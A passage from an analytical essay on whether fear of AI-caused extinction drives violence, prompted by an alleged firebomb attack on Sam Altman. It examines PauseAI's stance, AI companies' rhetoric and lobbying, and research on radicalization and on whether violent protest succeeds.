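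PauseAI claims that peaceful movements prevent violence, because frightened people would otherwise act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. The evidence is mixed. Moderators warned the accused, who allegedly attacked anyway. But fellow activists reported their fears about Sam Kirchner to the police and the companies, and nobody would have done so if he had had no colleagues.

Mowshowitz also criticises his own side. He wants campaigners to stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, and to stop saying that the companies brought an attack on themselves. He thinks they may still say that everyone will probably die if anyone builds a superintelligence, provided they believe it. This rule is sensible because the public needs the prediction to judge the danger, while the word "murderer" only adds a person to blame. Threats also come from the other side. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI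 companies, said that an investor had called for violence against him.

### What the companies say

Altman at first blamed words for the attack. In a blog post hours afterward, he mentioned an "incendiary" New Yorker profile that was critical of him and wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He later said he regretted the word "incendiary". The profile is an unlikely cause because it had appeared only days before the attack, and prosecutors say the accused had been planning for weeks.

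Altman also wrote that fear of AI was justified, and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Casey Newton replied in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* that AI executives had produced much of the rhetoric themselves. In 2015 Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

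Companies also say that AI is coming whatever anyone does. This suggests that lawful opposition is useless, whereas a warning of extinction suggests that the stakes are enormous. Experts told The National that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can create desperation. Om Malik's *Eat Your Words* (2026) similarly criticizes the industry's hyperbole and argues that companies should explain what a product does and let people judge the stakes for themselves.

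Newton adds that OpenAI has praised democratic control while lobbying against it. The company opposed a California safety bill that the governor then vetoed, worked to weaken the European Union's AI Act, and backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. Research summarised by The AI Daily Brief suggests that people who think democratic channels work are less likely to support violence. If so, a company that defeats every proposed law may do more than any activist to make the second premise believable. No study has tested this on people who fear extinction, and the accused could have feared AI just as much if the California bill had passed.

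### Belief, rhetoric and action

Very few people act on extreme beliefs. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko argue in *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017) that researchers should study radical opinion and radical action separately, because most people with radical opinions never do anything illegal, and some people join violent groups for friends, status or excitement. This gap between opinion and action is especially wide for fear of AI. The YouGov survey of October 2025 suggests that 53% of American adults, about 140 million people, think AI will probably destroy humanity, and prosecutors have accused one person of acting violently on that belief.

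Such a low rate means that something other than the belief must explain why this person allegedly attacked. One candidate is acute psychosis, which his lawyer has claimed. Warnings could still do harm, since one that doubled a tiny risk could lead to a death.

In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argues that expecting an apocalypse makes people more tolerant of risk and readier to support extreme measures. She compares fear of AI with the beliefs of Islamic State and of white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse. But the leaders of those movements tell their followers to kill, while PauseAI's leaders tell theirs not to, so the comparison cannot show what effect the belief in an apocalypse has on its own. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times, but hardly any of them are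 violent. Her other main example, the Zizians, is weak because none of the alleged motives for the killings linked to them involved AI.

In experiments reported in *Fueling the Fire* (2014), Nathan Kalmoe found that mildly violent metaphors in political messages, such as "fight", increased support for violence against politicians among people with aggressive personalities, particularly young adults. This supports Mowshowitz's advice about vocabulary more than it supports silence about extinction. The experiments measured attitudes after people read a short text, and nobody knows how much of the effect lasts or leads to action.

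Softer language may achieve less than Altman hopes. A 2023 review by Rachel Kleinfeld for the Carnegie Endowment, summarised by The AI Daily Brief, found that making political opponents feel warmer towards each other did not reduce support for violence. Another study in the same summary found that people who expect to become poorer are more likely to support political violence than people who are merely poor. Fear of extinction might have a similar effect, but the study was about economic prospects and may not apply to a danger that would affect everyone equally.

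Autumn 2026 provides a rough test. Public alarm rose sharply in September with Jacob Coxon's warning. No published evidence links the attacks in Montreal, Amsterdam and Berlin over the next three months to fear of extinction. The best-documented responses from people with that fear were a hunger strike, a blockade and a surge of volunteers for PauseAI.

There was no large wave of violence in the three months, but that period is too short to show whether alarm had a smaller effect. One attack in the 43 months after PauseAI began implies about 0.07 attacks in a typical three-month period. Even if the alarm had made attacks ten times as likely, the chance of seeing none would still have been about even.

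### Whether violence advances a cause

Campaigners who say that violence fails usually rely on research by Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), they compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Non-violent campaigns can attract far more people, including older people, cautious people and sometimes the police. Stop AI takes its target of 3.5% of the population from Chenoweth's later work.

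These campaigns tried to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or win independence. A treaty on AI would not require anyone to give up power, but many governments would have to agree to it. The study also covers only campaigns large enough to leave a record, so it probably misses small peaceful movements that failed unnoticed. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of non-violent revolutions and only 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010.

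Other researchers question the division between violent and non-violent campaigns, because many "non-violent" campaigns include riots. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley's *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018) found that riots were associated with political liberalisation across 103 non-democratic countries between 1990 and 2004. That finding concerns crowds fighting the police under dictatorships, so it is weak evidence that a lone attacker with a firebomb in California would succeed. Terrorist groups do worse. Max Abrahms's *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) found that 28 such groups had achieved 7% of their 42 policy goals.

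Experiments measure public opinion more directly. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay summarised a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of studies in which people read news articles about protests. Articles about non-violent protest increased support for the cause by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average reader above about 60% of those who had not read them. Articles about violent protest changed support by −0.04 (confidence interval −0.19 to 0.12). Violence didn't help in these experiments, but they don't show that it backfired. The reader was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 40% confident that they do harm. Mowshowitz's claim that "nothing hurts your cause more" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. A second reader added that journals may be reluctant to publish findings that violence works.

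An attack might help moderates by making them look reasonable, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. Herbert Haines found in the 1980s that outside funding for moderate American civil rights groups rose as militant groups and riots became more prominent. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reported two experiments with 2,772 participants, in which radical tactics by one faction increased support for a more moderate one. But Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) studied 106 mass non-violent campaigns and found that a simultaneous armed struggle did not make them more likely to succeed and tended to reduce participation.

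The benefit found in the experiments depends on people seeing two separate factions. After the April attack, some commentators described the accused as a PauseAI activist, which would cancel that benefit and might turn it into harm. Police interest in AI's critics was already growing, and this is another harm that a survey of readers would not measure.

The movement has not visibly shrunk since the attack, and the San Francisco march in July was at least as large as the one in March. This does not show whether the attack helped or hurt the movement, because AI also advanced quickly over those months and gave people new reasons to worry.
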